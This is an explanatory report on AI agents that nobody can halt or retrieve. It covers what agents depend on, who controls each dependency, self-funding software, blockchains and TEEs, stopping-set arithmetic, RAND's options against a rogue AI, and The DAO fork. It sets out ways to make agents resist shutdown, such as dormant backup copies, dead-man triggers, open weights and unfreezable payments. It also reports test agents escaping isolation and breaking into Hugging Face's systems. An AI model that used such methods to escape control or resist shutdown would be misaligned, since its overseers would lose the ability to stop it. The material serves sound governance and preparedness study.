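# AI agents that nobody can halt or retrieve: blockchains, decentralized compute and anonymous hosting

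## What keeps an AI agent running, and who can normally stop it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over many steps. It can search the web, write and run code, send messages and make payments, and it uses the result of each action to help choose the next. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for another. The person or organisation that launches or runs an agent is its operator.

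Almost every agent in commercial use has an operator who can switch it off, and several companies could also do so without asking the operator. Since at least the 1990s, though, some programmers have tried to design software that would keep running whether or not its author still wanted it to, and some AI agents now build on their designs. An agent is unrecallable if nobody, including its operator, can halt it or get it back. How close an agent can come to this depends on what it needs to keep acting and who supplies it.

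### Six things an agent needs

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program wrapped around it. The program sends the model a description of the task and of what has happened so far, the model returns text, and the program carries out whatever action the text names. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, builds on this division. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and no email is sent until the program that holds the account acts on it. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, which people can stop by ordinary means such as revoking a password or closing an account.

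The model and the program usually run on different machines belonging to different firms. The agent also needs somewhere to store its memory, because a model by itself retains nothing between requests. It needs keys and passwords for the services it uses, money to pay for them, and a network connection to reach them.

| What the agent needs | Who usually controls it | How that party stops the agent |
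|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that developed it | Refuses the agent's requests, or withdraws the model from everyone |
| A computer for the program | A cloud company, or the operator | Shuts down the server or closes the account |
| Storage for memory | Usually the same cloud company or operator | Locks or deletes the files, so that a restarted agent has lost its records |
| Keys and passwords | The operator, and each service that issued them | Revokes them, after which the services reject the agent |
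| Money | The operator, through a bank or card company | Stops paying, and suppliers cut the agent off |
| A network connection | A cloud company or internet provider | Disconnects the machine |

These controls work at different speeds. Cutting the network takes effect at once, while an agent with prepaid accounts may run for weeks after its operator stops paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's expenses as model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the cost of retrying failed attempts. It calls termination trivial when the agent depends on a sponsor for all of these, because the sponsor can end the process or revoke the credentials.

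Whoever controls a model can stop the most agents, because many agents share a few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1. An agent that could run on nothing else would have stopped, whatever its operator wanted. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let the user choose among model providers, which reduces the operator's dependence on any one company and therefore that company's ability to stop the agent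 alone.

The operator's own controls are patchy. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n), and some business platforms cannot stop one agent without stopping them all. The researchers relied on public documentation and did not test whether it was accurate. A customer without a stop button can still cancel the account or revoke the agent's passwords.

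### Where an ordinary stop falls short

Stopping one component of an agent may leave others running. Perez finds a gap at each point where somebody can intervene. If the model stops responding, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a tool becomes unavailable, the program may substitute another. If the server goes down, somebody can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made.

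Work that an agent has started may also continue after the agent is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists tasks the agent has delegated to a second agent, actions it has scheduled for later, and programs it has launched that run independently. It also describes a program that waits for a regular signal from the agent and begins a task when the signal stops, so switching off the agent triggers the task. Anyone who wants to stop the agent without triggering the task has to find and disable that program first.

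People who have no authority over an agent can sometimes stop what it is doing to them. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Of these, 700 compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but only OpenAI controlled the ones running the agents.

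People who can stop an AI system do not always do so. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The database mixes deepfakes and fraud with vehicles and agents, so this figure does not measure how often agents get out of control. In cases such as deepfakes, somebody usually had the practical ability to intervene but lacked clear authority, whereas in cases involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical means.

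### Technologies that remove a gatekeeper

Every row of the table includes someone who can refuse to keep the agent running. Over the past two decades, engineers have developed technologies for quite different purposes that remove the need for some of these people.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file and sells access to the model's answers. An *open-weight model* is one whose file the developer has published. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

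For money, the corresponding technology is the *blockchain*, a record of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many independent computers maintain together. IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of the Web Looks a Lot Like the Bitcoin Blockchain* describes the blockchain of Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, as a public database that everyone can see and no one can destroy. The difficulty is getting the computers to agree on the order of transactions. If someone signs two payments that spend the same coin, both signatures are valid, and nothing in the payments shows which came first. Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, explains that Bitcoin settles the order by a vote weighted by computing power, so a cheat would need more computing power than all the other participants combined. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, was then designing Ethereum, a blockchain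 that can also run programs.

Spending cryptocurrency requires the right cryptographic key, which is a long secret number. Getting a key takes no application or identity check, so a program can hold one as easily as a person can. Bitcoin and Ethereum are *permissionless*, meaning that anyone can use them and no gatekeeper approves or removes users. But they also carry *stablecoins*, tokens that track the value of a national currency. Companies often issue these tokens and may keep the power to freeze them.

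People still have some control over a blockchain. In March 2013, a mismatch between two versions of the Bitcoin software split the record into two branches. The operators of the large mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power, met in a chat channel and agreed to back one branch. After six hours it had overtaken the other, which the network then abandoned. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin (2014) calls this a deliberate majority attack that the community regarded as legitimate.

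A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain and executed by all the computers that maintain it. In Buterin's example, a client locks up $500 for a website, and the code releases the money when the client approves the work. If the client and the developer disagree, a judge decides after seven days. Once a smart contract is in place, nobody can alter it except in ways its own code allows. Many authors therefore include an *admin key*, a cryptographic key that lets its holder change, pause or end the contract. An author who leaves it out has no more power over the contract than a stranger does. Because every participating computer repeats the calculation, smart contracts are much too slow and expensive for running a large AI model. A smart contract can hold an agent's funds and enforce rules about them, but the model has to run somewhere else.

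An agent also needs a computer, and whoever owns that computer can ordinarily read everything on it, including the keys to the agent's money. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor meant to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The processor can also prove to an outsider which program it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. The owner can still unplug the machine, but *decentralized compute markets*, in which many independent owners rent out computers, usually for cryptocurrency, make any one owner replaceable.

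### Programs that pay their own way

The idea of software that supports itself is older than nearly all of these technologies. In *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), a message to a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers, the cryptographer Adam Back proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space, where programs could run on other people's computers for as long as they paid. He wanted to keep services such as anonymous email running. The programs might send their profits home, he wrote, or spend them on spreading further. He also saw that people might refuse to host them, because an agent could pay its rent on time while breaking into other machines. Hosts would not be expected to inspect the code, which would spread the legal risk and make the system harder to attack. Back lacked a currency that a program could hold, and Bitcoin started only in 2009.

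Two years after that, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz described a program that supports itself with bitcoin, and the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell worked out an example in the same discussion. *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) begins with a simple file-hosting site. A customer sends enough bitcoin for a day's storage and one download, and the site deletes the file if the balance stays negative for too long. The site pays for its own server from these fees, and when it has money to spare, it rents a second server and installs a copy of itself there.

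Finding that second server was difficult because no AI of the time could look for a hosting company and work out how to sign up, so Maxwell had StorJ buy the knowledge from people. It would invite offers for an installation script, and the person offering one would also pay for the new copy. The parent would test the copy, send it customers and take a share of its profits. Until the copy had proved itself, the parent could terminate it. The parent would then repay the investor with interest and give up control, after which only the hosting company could shut the copy down. Maxwell's partial answer to that was to have dormant backups that would start up only if the original stopped running.

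In 2011, the hosting company was a serious obstacle because most providers did not accept bitcoin. A dishonest provider could also steal the program's wallet. The Bitcoin Wiki proposes a remedy that resembles later TEEs. The new copy would create its key inside a protected part of the processor, and the parent would send start-up money only after the chip had proved which program made the key. The wiki describes this as good enough for sums that are not extremely large.

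Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who worked on Bitcoin, took the idea to a wider public. *The Future of Money* (Duivestein, 2014) reports that he spoke about machines as economic agents in their own right at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on August 23, 2013. His best-known example, which he presents as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, is a taxi that owns itself. The car bids for passengers, pays for its fuel, insurance and repairs, and hires human programmers to improve its software, trying each new version on half its trips before adopting it. Cars with surplus earnings pool them to order a new car from the factory, and the new car pays them back out of its fares. A car that cannot cover its costs runs out of fuel and goes for salvage.

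Hearn assumed driverless cars, which nobody could yet buy, but not advanced AI. He chose bitcoin because banks might balk at a customer that was neither a person nor a company. David Bailey, a car industry specialist at Aston Business School, thought the technology plausible within 10 to 20 years but the economics hopeless, since large fleets would buy and run their cars more cheaply. This is a fair objection to self-supporting programs in general, because one that competes with large firms can go bankrupt without anybody stopping it. For Hearn, however, efficiency was only part of the appeal. The summary of a later talk, Hearn (2015), in *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines*, describes infrastructure meant "to remove power from the people who designed them".

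Buterin's 2013 article imagines a company that exists only as a program spread over thousands of computers, and explains why it would be hard to build. To buy anything online, the program would usually have to present a secret key. The whole request, including the key, would have to exist on some machine, whose owner could copy the key. The program's only reliable way to learn facts about the world, such as the temperature in Berlin, would be to poll people and reward those who agree with the majority. Online services change or close, and a program of that period could not adapt. Buterin concluded that it would have to rely on human help. An attacker could also take control of it. If control of its money required 501 of 1,000 keys, the attacker could pose as thousands of separate computers, join the network and collect a majority.

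In his 2014 article, Buterin defines an *autonomous agent* as one that needs no specific human involvement. People may have built the hardware, but nobody needs to know that the agent exists. His examples are the computer virus, which already existed, and a more benign cloud service that rents servers and copies itself onto them. A *decentralized autonomous organisation*, or DAO, also makes decisions by code and has its own money, but it depends on people to do the work it cannot do, which he sums up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The term DAO has since narrowed and, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, now refers to organisations that run through smart contracts on an existing blockchain.

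A DAO can no longer act if its people walk away, whereas an autonomous agent doesn't depend on such people. Buterin ranked agents among the hardest things to create because their surroundings are hostile and change quickly. For example, a hosting company might single out every copy of the program and replace it with one that cheats. His scale of versatility runs from a program that can rent servers from a few named companies, to one that can work out how to rent from any provider given only a link to its website, to a full AI. In 2014 only the bottom of that scale was within reach. Language models have since moved agents a good way up it, and a coding agent can now routinely write the installation script that StorJ would have had to buy. Qu and colleagues therefore treat self-supporting agents as a near-term possibility, but they identify the same weak point that Maxwell tried to get around,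 which is that an agent with plenty of money still stops when the one company hosting it shuts down the server.

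## What it means that nobody can halt or retrieve an agent

An agent is unrecallable only if no party can halt or retrieve it within a stated time and at a stated cost. To *halt* an agent is to make every running copy of it stop acting. To *retrieve* it is to regain control of the agent, its keys and its copies, so that nobody else can start it again. An agent does not qualify if one hosting company can switch it off, however carefully its author designed the rest of it. Calling an agent unstoppable means little without specifying which parties must be unable to stop it, how long they have and how much they may spend.

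### Halting an agent without getting it back

Retrieving an agent means gaining control of every copy, so anyone who has retrieved one can also halt it. But an agent can be halted without being retrieved. A hosting company can shut down the only running copy while the operator, or a thief, keeps the files and starts them on another machine. Such an agent is not unrecallable, because it can be halted, but whoever halted it may have to do so again.

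If the files are public, this can go on indefinitely. In early 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central server Meta could delete the model from, and it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

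Many developers now publish their models' weights on purpose, and they can't take them back either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight models and how governments regulate them, adds that users can get around the safeguards by training the model further. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) contrasts open-weight models with the Claude models that Anthropic was able to withdraw in June because it hosted them itself. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, because the developer has lost control of the models.

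A model is only one part of an agent. Someone who downloads published weights and a published agent program gets a new agent of the same design, without the old one's memory, accounts or money. It is more useful to count a restarted program as the same agent only if it has the old one's keys or memory. If every restart counted, nobody could ever retrieve an agent built from public parts, even one that its operator switched off an hour after launch. An operator who destroys every copy of the keys and memory has ended that particular agent, but strangers may go on launching others like it, and the distinction matters little to the people whom such agents defraud.

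Halting an agent is also more disruptive when nobody can retrieve it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI operating outside human control into containment, which stops the incident by denying the AI its infrastructure, and neutralization, which removes the threat. If the authorities lift containment before neutralizing the AI, they face the same threat again. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart from them. A government that had cut off a network to contain the AI would therefore have to keep the network down until it was confident that no copies remained.

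### The operator, any single party, or any coalition

The claim that nobody can stop an agent varies in strength. Sometimes it means only that the operator can't, perhaps because he gave up his password or designed the agent to choose its own. The company that hosts the agent may still be able to stop it within minutes. A stronger claim is that no single party can stop the agent, and the strongest is that no group acting together could.

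In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Botao Amber Hu of the University of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai define sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence", meaning that no single party can in practice shut the system down. They call this negative sovereignty because the agent resists being terminated but doesn't rule over anybody. They also separate it from autonomy. An agent that makes all its own decisions may have no sovereignty if it runs on an ordinary cloud server, since the cloud company can switch it off, while a program that follows a few rigid rules on a blockchain may have a great deal. Sovereignty thus comes from where an agent runs, and the same program would lose it by moving to an ordinary cloud.

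How firmly an agent resists termination depends on what Hu and Rong call *infrastructural hardness*. They describe six layers:

- the cables and data centres that carry the internet
- the internet's protocols
- the blockchain
- the protocol that matches computing jobs with independently owned machines
- the trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor
- the agent itself, with its model, memory and keys

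An agent's hardness increases when more computers in more places run it, when it alone holds its keys, when nobody can alter its code after launch, and when its income doesn't depend on one provider. Hu and Rong rate Spore.fun, a platform whose agents keep their keys in TEEs and issue their own tokens, close to the maximum. They say even the original developers cannot terminate an agent or read its keys. They rate Truth Terminal lower. This AI persona raised $50,000 in bitcoin through its X account, which X could have suspended. An agent can also be sovereign over only one thing. Freysa, for example, guarded a prize fund that people tried to talk it into releasing, and no human could overrule its decisions about the money.

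Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from every layer but remains vulnerable to failures at any of them. The vulnerability matters more, because someone who wants to stop the agent needs to defeat only one layer and will choose the weakest. For instance, an agent that keeps its keys in a TEE but sends its requests to a commercial model provider still stops when that provider refuses them.

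The word "unilateral" in the definition also means that it doesn't cover coalitions. Hu and Rong acknowledge that several parties acting together might stop an agent that none of them could stop alone. They name the operators of a blockchain as one such group, and add that agents depend on token markets for money and on computer owners for processing, which gives others some leverage. A coalition might therefore be able to stop even a Spore.fun agent that fully meets their definition.

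If all the computer owners in the world switched off their machines, every program would stop. The strongest claim, that no coalition could halt an agent, is therefore false of any agent unless the claim limits how long the coalition may take and how much it may spend.

### Limits on time and cost

Suppose an agent has paid for three weeks of hosting in advance, and its suppliers will cut it off when that time runs out. People can stop this agent within a month but perhaps not within a day. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the agent does in the meantime, since three weeks of unwanted advertising would do less harm than an afternoon of emptying bank accounts. Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For incidents caused by AI systems interacting too quickly for human oversight, he recommends setting up automatic circuit breakers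 beforehand, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange.

Whether people halt an agent also depends on how much damage and effort they will accept to do it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He argues that an advanced AI needs data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate on a global scale, and that people could in principle take all of these away. In the most severe class of incident, the authorities would shut down the power supply and accept catastrophic damage, including the loss of life-support equipment. Nobody would do this to stop an agent that sends spam. It makes sense to accept more damage and effort to stop a more harmful agent, so a mere nuisance may outlast a much more dangerous agent because nobody thinks it worth removing.

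*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a threat severe enough to justify almost any damage done in stopping it: an AI outside human control that is spreading around the world and threatens catastrophe for people at large and for the US government. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do on its own and at short notice. It could set off electromagnetic pulses, shut down the internet, or release software that fights the AI. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

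A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. The field also stays above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses could cripple power grids that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like a first strike, unless Washington had convinced them of its intentions. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be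 a viable option, and adds that if the authorities know which machines to target, they would do better to cut the power.

Vermeer considers three ways of shutting down the internet.

| Method | What would make it work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes by which networks find one another | Nearly all the largest backbone providers act at once | Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes |
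| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | All 12 organisations that run them cooperate; nine have their headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic | There are over 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links |

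He considers the domain name system the most feasible target and complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time. Even a perfect internet shutdown would only keep copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating, and each copy could keep running on its own machine. People would still have to find and remove the copies, without the internet to help them organise the search.

Vermeer describes two kinds of software that do not yet exist. The first, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the AI needs. The second, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for copies of the AI and delete them. It could use entire data centres while its target scavenged for machines, but the restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than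 the other options, but he calls them highly speculative and warns that they could escape control themselves. He treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the AI might discover and use it, but without one the vermin could also become impossible to halt.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore more important. He is pessimistic about one government acting alone and in a hurry against an extremely capable AI that is already widespread. He expects that countries that had planned together would have more options. An ordinary agent on a few dozen rented servers is much easier to stop, because the local measures he leaves out would often be enough.

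### Parties that could stop an agent but do not

A party that can stop an agent may be unwilling to. A computer owner may prefer to keep collecting rent, and a stablecoin issuer may wait for a court order before it freezes funds. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a society depends so heavily on AI systems that its members cannot collectively decide to turn them off, even though the switches still work.

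People who could stop an AI are often unwilling to because of the harm that stopping it would cause, but they can reduce that harm in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more robust, partly because officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know that the public will get through it. Such preparation makes more ways of stopping the AI acceptable, though it doesn't weaken the AI itself.

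In other cases the party that could act doesn't know that it should. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, but did not know at the time that they were its own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar situation in a crisis exercise at RAND, where players responding to an attack learned only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Participants saw establishing who was responsible as a key need, and thought an effective response nearly impossible once the agents had proliferated. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency, and warned that containment may fail if people detect the danger late.

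An agent is unrecallable only if its host is unable to stop it. If the host is unwilling, a court can order it to act or somebody can pay it to, and if it is unaware, somebody can tell it. Secure hardware makes it harder to distinguish ignorance from inability. As Hu and Rong explain, a computer's owner cannot tell what a TEE on it is running, so an owner who would gladly shut down a certain agent may be unable to find out that he hosts it. He can still stop it by refusing every sealed job, but then he loses all his other customers who run sealed jobs. If he remains unaware past the time limit, the effect is the same as if he were unable to stop the agent.

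### A simple model of stopping an agent

Suppose an agent needs several things, such as a computer, a way to pay and a model, and various suppliers can provide each one. The agent runs as long as every need has at least one supplier left. A *stopping set* is a group of parties who could halt the agent by acting together. In this model, all the suppliers of any one need form a stopping set, and the need with the fewest suppliers has the smallest set.

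Suppliers can also be replaced. Suppose a need has N suppliers at the start, new ones become available at a rate of a per week, and the agent's opponents remove r per week. After t weeks, N + (a − r)t suppliers are left. If r is no greater than a, the number never reaches zero and the agent keeps running. If r is greater, the last supplier disappears after N/(r − a) weeks. To finish in exactly T weeks, opponents have to remove N + aT suppliers, which costs c(N + aT) if each removal costs c. They can calculate this cost for each need and target the one that is cheapest to cut off. If even that costs more than the limit, or if they can't remove suppliers fast enough, the agent is unrecallable by that standard.

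Suppose an agent can run on any of 40 hosts, pays in three stablecoins, each from a different issuer, and uses a model from one provider. Two new hosts become available each week. Opponents who remove five hosts a week would need a little over 13 weeks to eliminate them all, removing about 67 in total. To finish in four weeks, they would have to remove 48, or 12 a week. They could instead ask the three issuers to freeze the agent's tokens. The easiest option would be to ask the model provider to refuse its requests. Because the provider alone can stop this agent, having 40 hosts doesn't make it any harder to stop.

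Now the operator replaces the model with an open-weight one and stores copies of its weights with the agent, so no provider can refuse the agent's requests any longer. The agent loses some ability, but perhaps not much, since the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The hosts also need stronger hardware, because they now have to run the model as well as the program. If only 12 of the 40 have powerful enough processors, the agent loses more than two-thirds of its hosts but is still harder to stop than before.

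| Version of the agent | Hosts | Token issuers | Model providers | Smallest stopping set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, three stablecoins | 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 (the model provider) |
| Open-weight model, three stablecoins | 12 | 3 | None needed | 3 (the token issuers) |
| Open-weight model, bitcoin | 12 | None needed | None needed | 12 (the hosts) |

In the last version, the agent pays in bitcoin, which has no issuer who could freeze it. The hosts are then the weak point, and their number and the rate at which new ones appear begin to matter. If the agent's opponents can remove only two hosts a week and two new ones replace them, the agent keeps running.

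The numbers are invented, and the model is incomplete. It treats suppliers as independent, but all three token issuers may be subject to the same court, which could then stop the second version with a single order. It assumes that the agent stops as soon as a need goes unmet, but an agent that has prepaid its hosts can keep running for a while with its funds frozen. It also counts only the number of parties needed to stop the agent, and the smallest group is not always the one that can do so with the least disruption. An AI model provider that can identify the agent's account can close it with almost no disruption. A provider that can't may have to withdraw the AI model from all its customers, as Anthropic did in June. In that case, three issuers could freeze the agent's tokens with less disruption.

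Someone may be able to stop an agent without removing any supplier, for example by finding a flaw in its program or planting text in its memory that leads the model to shut it down. So an agent needs a large stopping set to be unrecallable, but having one doesn't guarantee it.

### Comparison with the Nakamoto coefficient

The rule of judging a system by its weakest part comes from earlier work on blockchains. In *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), Srinivasan and Lee proposed a measure named after Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. For each of a system's essential subsystems, such as the miners who process transactions and the developers who write the software, one counts the fewest entities that together hold 51% of the capacity. The lowest count is the system's *minimum Nakamoto coefficient*.

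Srinivasan and Lee first considered the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, but it doesn't show how many parties an attacker has to compromise. They imagine a blockchain with 1,000 exchanges and 10 miners. Ownership of capacity is more unequal among the exchanges, so they look like the weak point when judged by the Gini coefficient. But an attacker might have to compromise only three miners, compared with 57 exchanges.

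When they applied their own measure to Bitcoin and Ethereum in July 2017, both scored 1. Each network had thousands of participants, but most of Bitcoin's ran the same program, Bitcoin Core, and most of Ethereum's ran geth. An attacker who compromised that one program would compromise the network. Two developers had also made over half of the recorded changes to geth.

The Nakamoto coefficient measures how many parties it takes to capture a system, whereas a stopping set has to cut off an agent completely. A majority of the miners can take over a blockchain, but an agent that has lost 39 of its 40 hosts can still run on the last one. If the 40 hosts are of equal size, their Nakamoto coefficient is 21, but the stopping set contains all 40. Srinivasan and Lee allow for thresholds other than 51%, and the two counts agree at a threshold of 100%. Their measure also describes a system at a single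 moment and leaves out how fast new suppliers appear. That omission matters more for an agent that can move to a new host every week than for a blockchain, which an attacker may need to control only briefly.

Both measures depend on what is counted. Srinivasan and Lee point out that Ethereum would score 1 if its founder counted as an essential subsystem. Bitcoin would score 1 if countries were counted instead of companies, because more than half of its mining took place in China at the time. They leave open what to count, and researchers still disagree about such choices. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to measure blockchain decentralization, found no widely accepted method. Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, also objects to naming a measure after Nakamoto.

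The easiest mistake in listing an agent's needs is to leave one out. A list for Truth Terminal that covered only its model, server and bitcoin would miss the X account through which it reached its supporters. X could have cut it off from them by suspending that account, although the program would have kept running.

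## Code on blockchains that its authors cannot change

Of the six things an agent needs, money is the easiest to put beyond anyone's control, because a smart contract can hold it without any company having to keep a server running. How far out of reach the money is depends on what powers the contract's author keeps and what the people who run the blockchain are willing to do.

### How a contract becomes unchangeable

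The author of a contract writes it in a programming language such as Solidity and compiles it into simpler instructions that Ethereum's *nodes*, the computers that maintain the blockchain, can execute. The author then sends these instructions to the network in a transaction, paying a fee in ether, Ethereum's currency, and the nodes store the code at a new address. Ethereum's developer guide *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that anyone may deploy a contract this way, and that the contract has its own balance. Unlike a person's account, a contract's account has no private key, and money leaves it only in the ways its code allows.

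The guide's toy example is a vending machine contract that starts with 100 cupcakes and sells them to anyone for one ether each. It records whoever deployed it as the owner, and only the owner can refill it. The code has no instruction for changing the price or paying out ether, so the owner can't do either. If somebody deployed the example as printed, everything customers spent would stay in the contract permanently. If the owner lost his key, nobody could refill the machine or change its code, and every purchase would fail once the stock ran out.

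If the owner of one node alters his copy of the contract so that cupcakes are free, his node calculates different balances from all the others, and they reject the blocks it produces. To change the contract for everyone, he would have to persuade most of the network to adopt different rules.

An author who keeps an admin key can change what a contract does without persuading anybody. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another of Ethereum's guides, describes a popular arrangement that uses two contracts. Users deal with the first, called a proxy, which holds the money and the data. The proxy also stores the address of a second contract, which contains the instructions. The holder of the admin key can replace that address with another, and the proxy then follows new instructions, even though the code at each address is unchanged. Authors can share this power through a *multisig* contract, which may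 require, for example, four of seven key holders to approve a change. A *timelock* delays the change so that users who dislike it can take their money out first.

An author can give up the power to change a contract by replacing the admin's address with one for which nobody has a key. This can't be reversed, because only the admin can name a new admin. The author can also leave out the admin from the start. Either way, the author can't fix mistakes in the contract afterwards. Fixing mistakes is one of the main reasons people upgrade contracts, according to *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024).

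Admins seldom use their power to change a contract. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, examined 57,118 open-source proxy contracts on Ethereum and found that only 583, about 1%, had ever been upgraded. A contract that has stayed the same for years may still have an admin who could change it tomorrow. The only way to find out is to read its code and the code of any contracts it relies on, since a fixed contract may depend on one that can be changed. Liu and colleagues also found five proxies vulnerable to initialization attacks, in which an outsider runs a contract's set-up procedure and may become its admin, even if the author meant to keep control or to leave no one in control.

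Once deployed, a contract does nothing until a person, or a program with its own key, sends it a transaction and pays the fee. If no transaction comes, its code and balance stay intact. A contract also can't look up information outside the blockchain. One that depends on a share price, for example, relies on an *oracle*, a service that collects outside information and puts it on the blockchain. If the oracle closes, an unchangeable contract may be left holding money it has no way to release.

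The network can also alter what a contract does without touching its code. Ethereum charges for each instruction in units called *gas*, and its developers plan to raise some of these charges in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that most past transactions came out the same when researchers replayed them under the new charges, and that most of the problems disappeared when the sender allowed more gas. Some transactions still failed, typically because the contract's author had written an old gas figure into the code. The foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, advises the people who maintain these contracts to find the affected lines and test a fix, but nobody can do this for a contract that has no admin. Glamsterdam went live on one test network on October 6, 2026, but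 the foundation then postponed it on a second, and by early November had announced no date for Ethereum itself.

### The DAO and the fork that reversed a theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. People bought its tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. On June 17, 2016, Buterin (2016) announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that somebody was draining it. Members could leave the fund by splitting off their share into a new "child DAO". The attacker called the split function again from inside the first call, before it had finished, and so collected the same ether many times in one transaction. The stolen ether went into a child DAO, whose rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it immediately.

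The contract had run as written, and its authors had no admin key to take the money back. The delay, however, gave Ethereum's users time to consider a *hard fork*, a change to the blockchain's rules that splits the record in two if some participants refuse to adopt it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single entity, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make the decision. He and his colleagues were adding the fork to geth, the program that most of the network ran, and asked the community what it wanted.

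On July 20, at block 1,920,000, the fork moved about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, into a recovery contract from which The DAO's members could reclaim their money. Some of it came from the attacker's child DAO and some from another child DAO, where friendly hackers had moved ether to protect it. The nodes that adopted the fork changed the balances directly, without a transaction. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of the miners had moved to the forked chain and that members had already received about 4.5 million ether.

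Not everyone agreed with the fork. Fortune (2016) reported complaints that influential people who lobbied for it had put money into The DAO and stood to gain. The new software included a setting for staying on the old chain, and a minority used it. They named their chain Ethereum Classic, and its declaration of independence promised to keep the original blockchain free from censorship and interference by third parties. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin wrote that the foundation would concentrate on the forked chain but had never opposed other people running the code. The theft was not reversed on Ethereum Classic. By September, that chain's tokens were worth $119 million in total, and the thief still held about 5% of them, around $7 million by Fortune's account.

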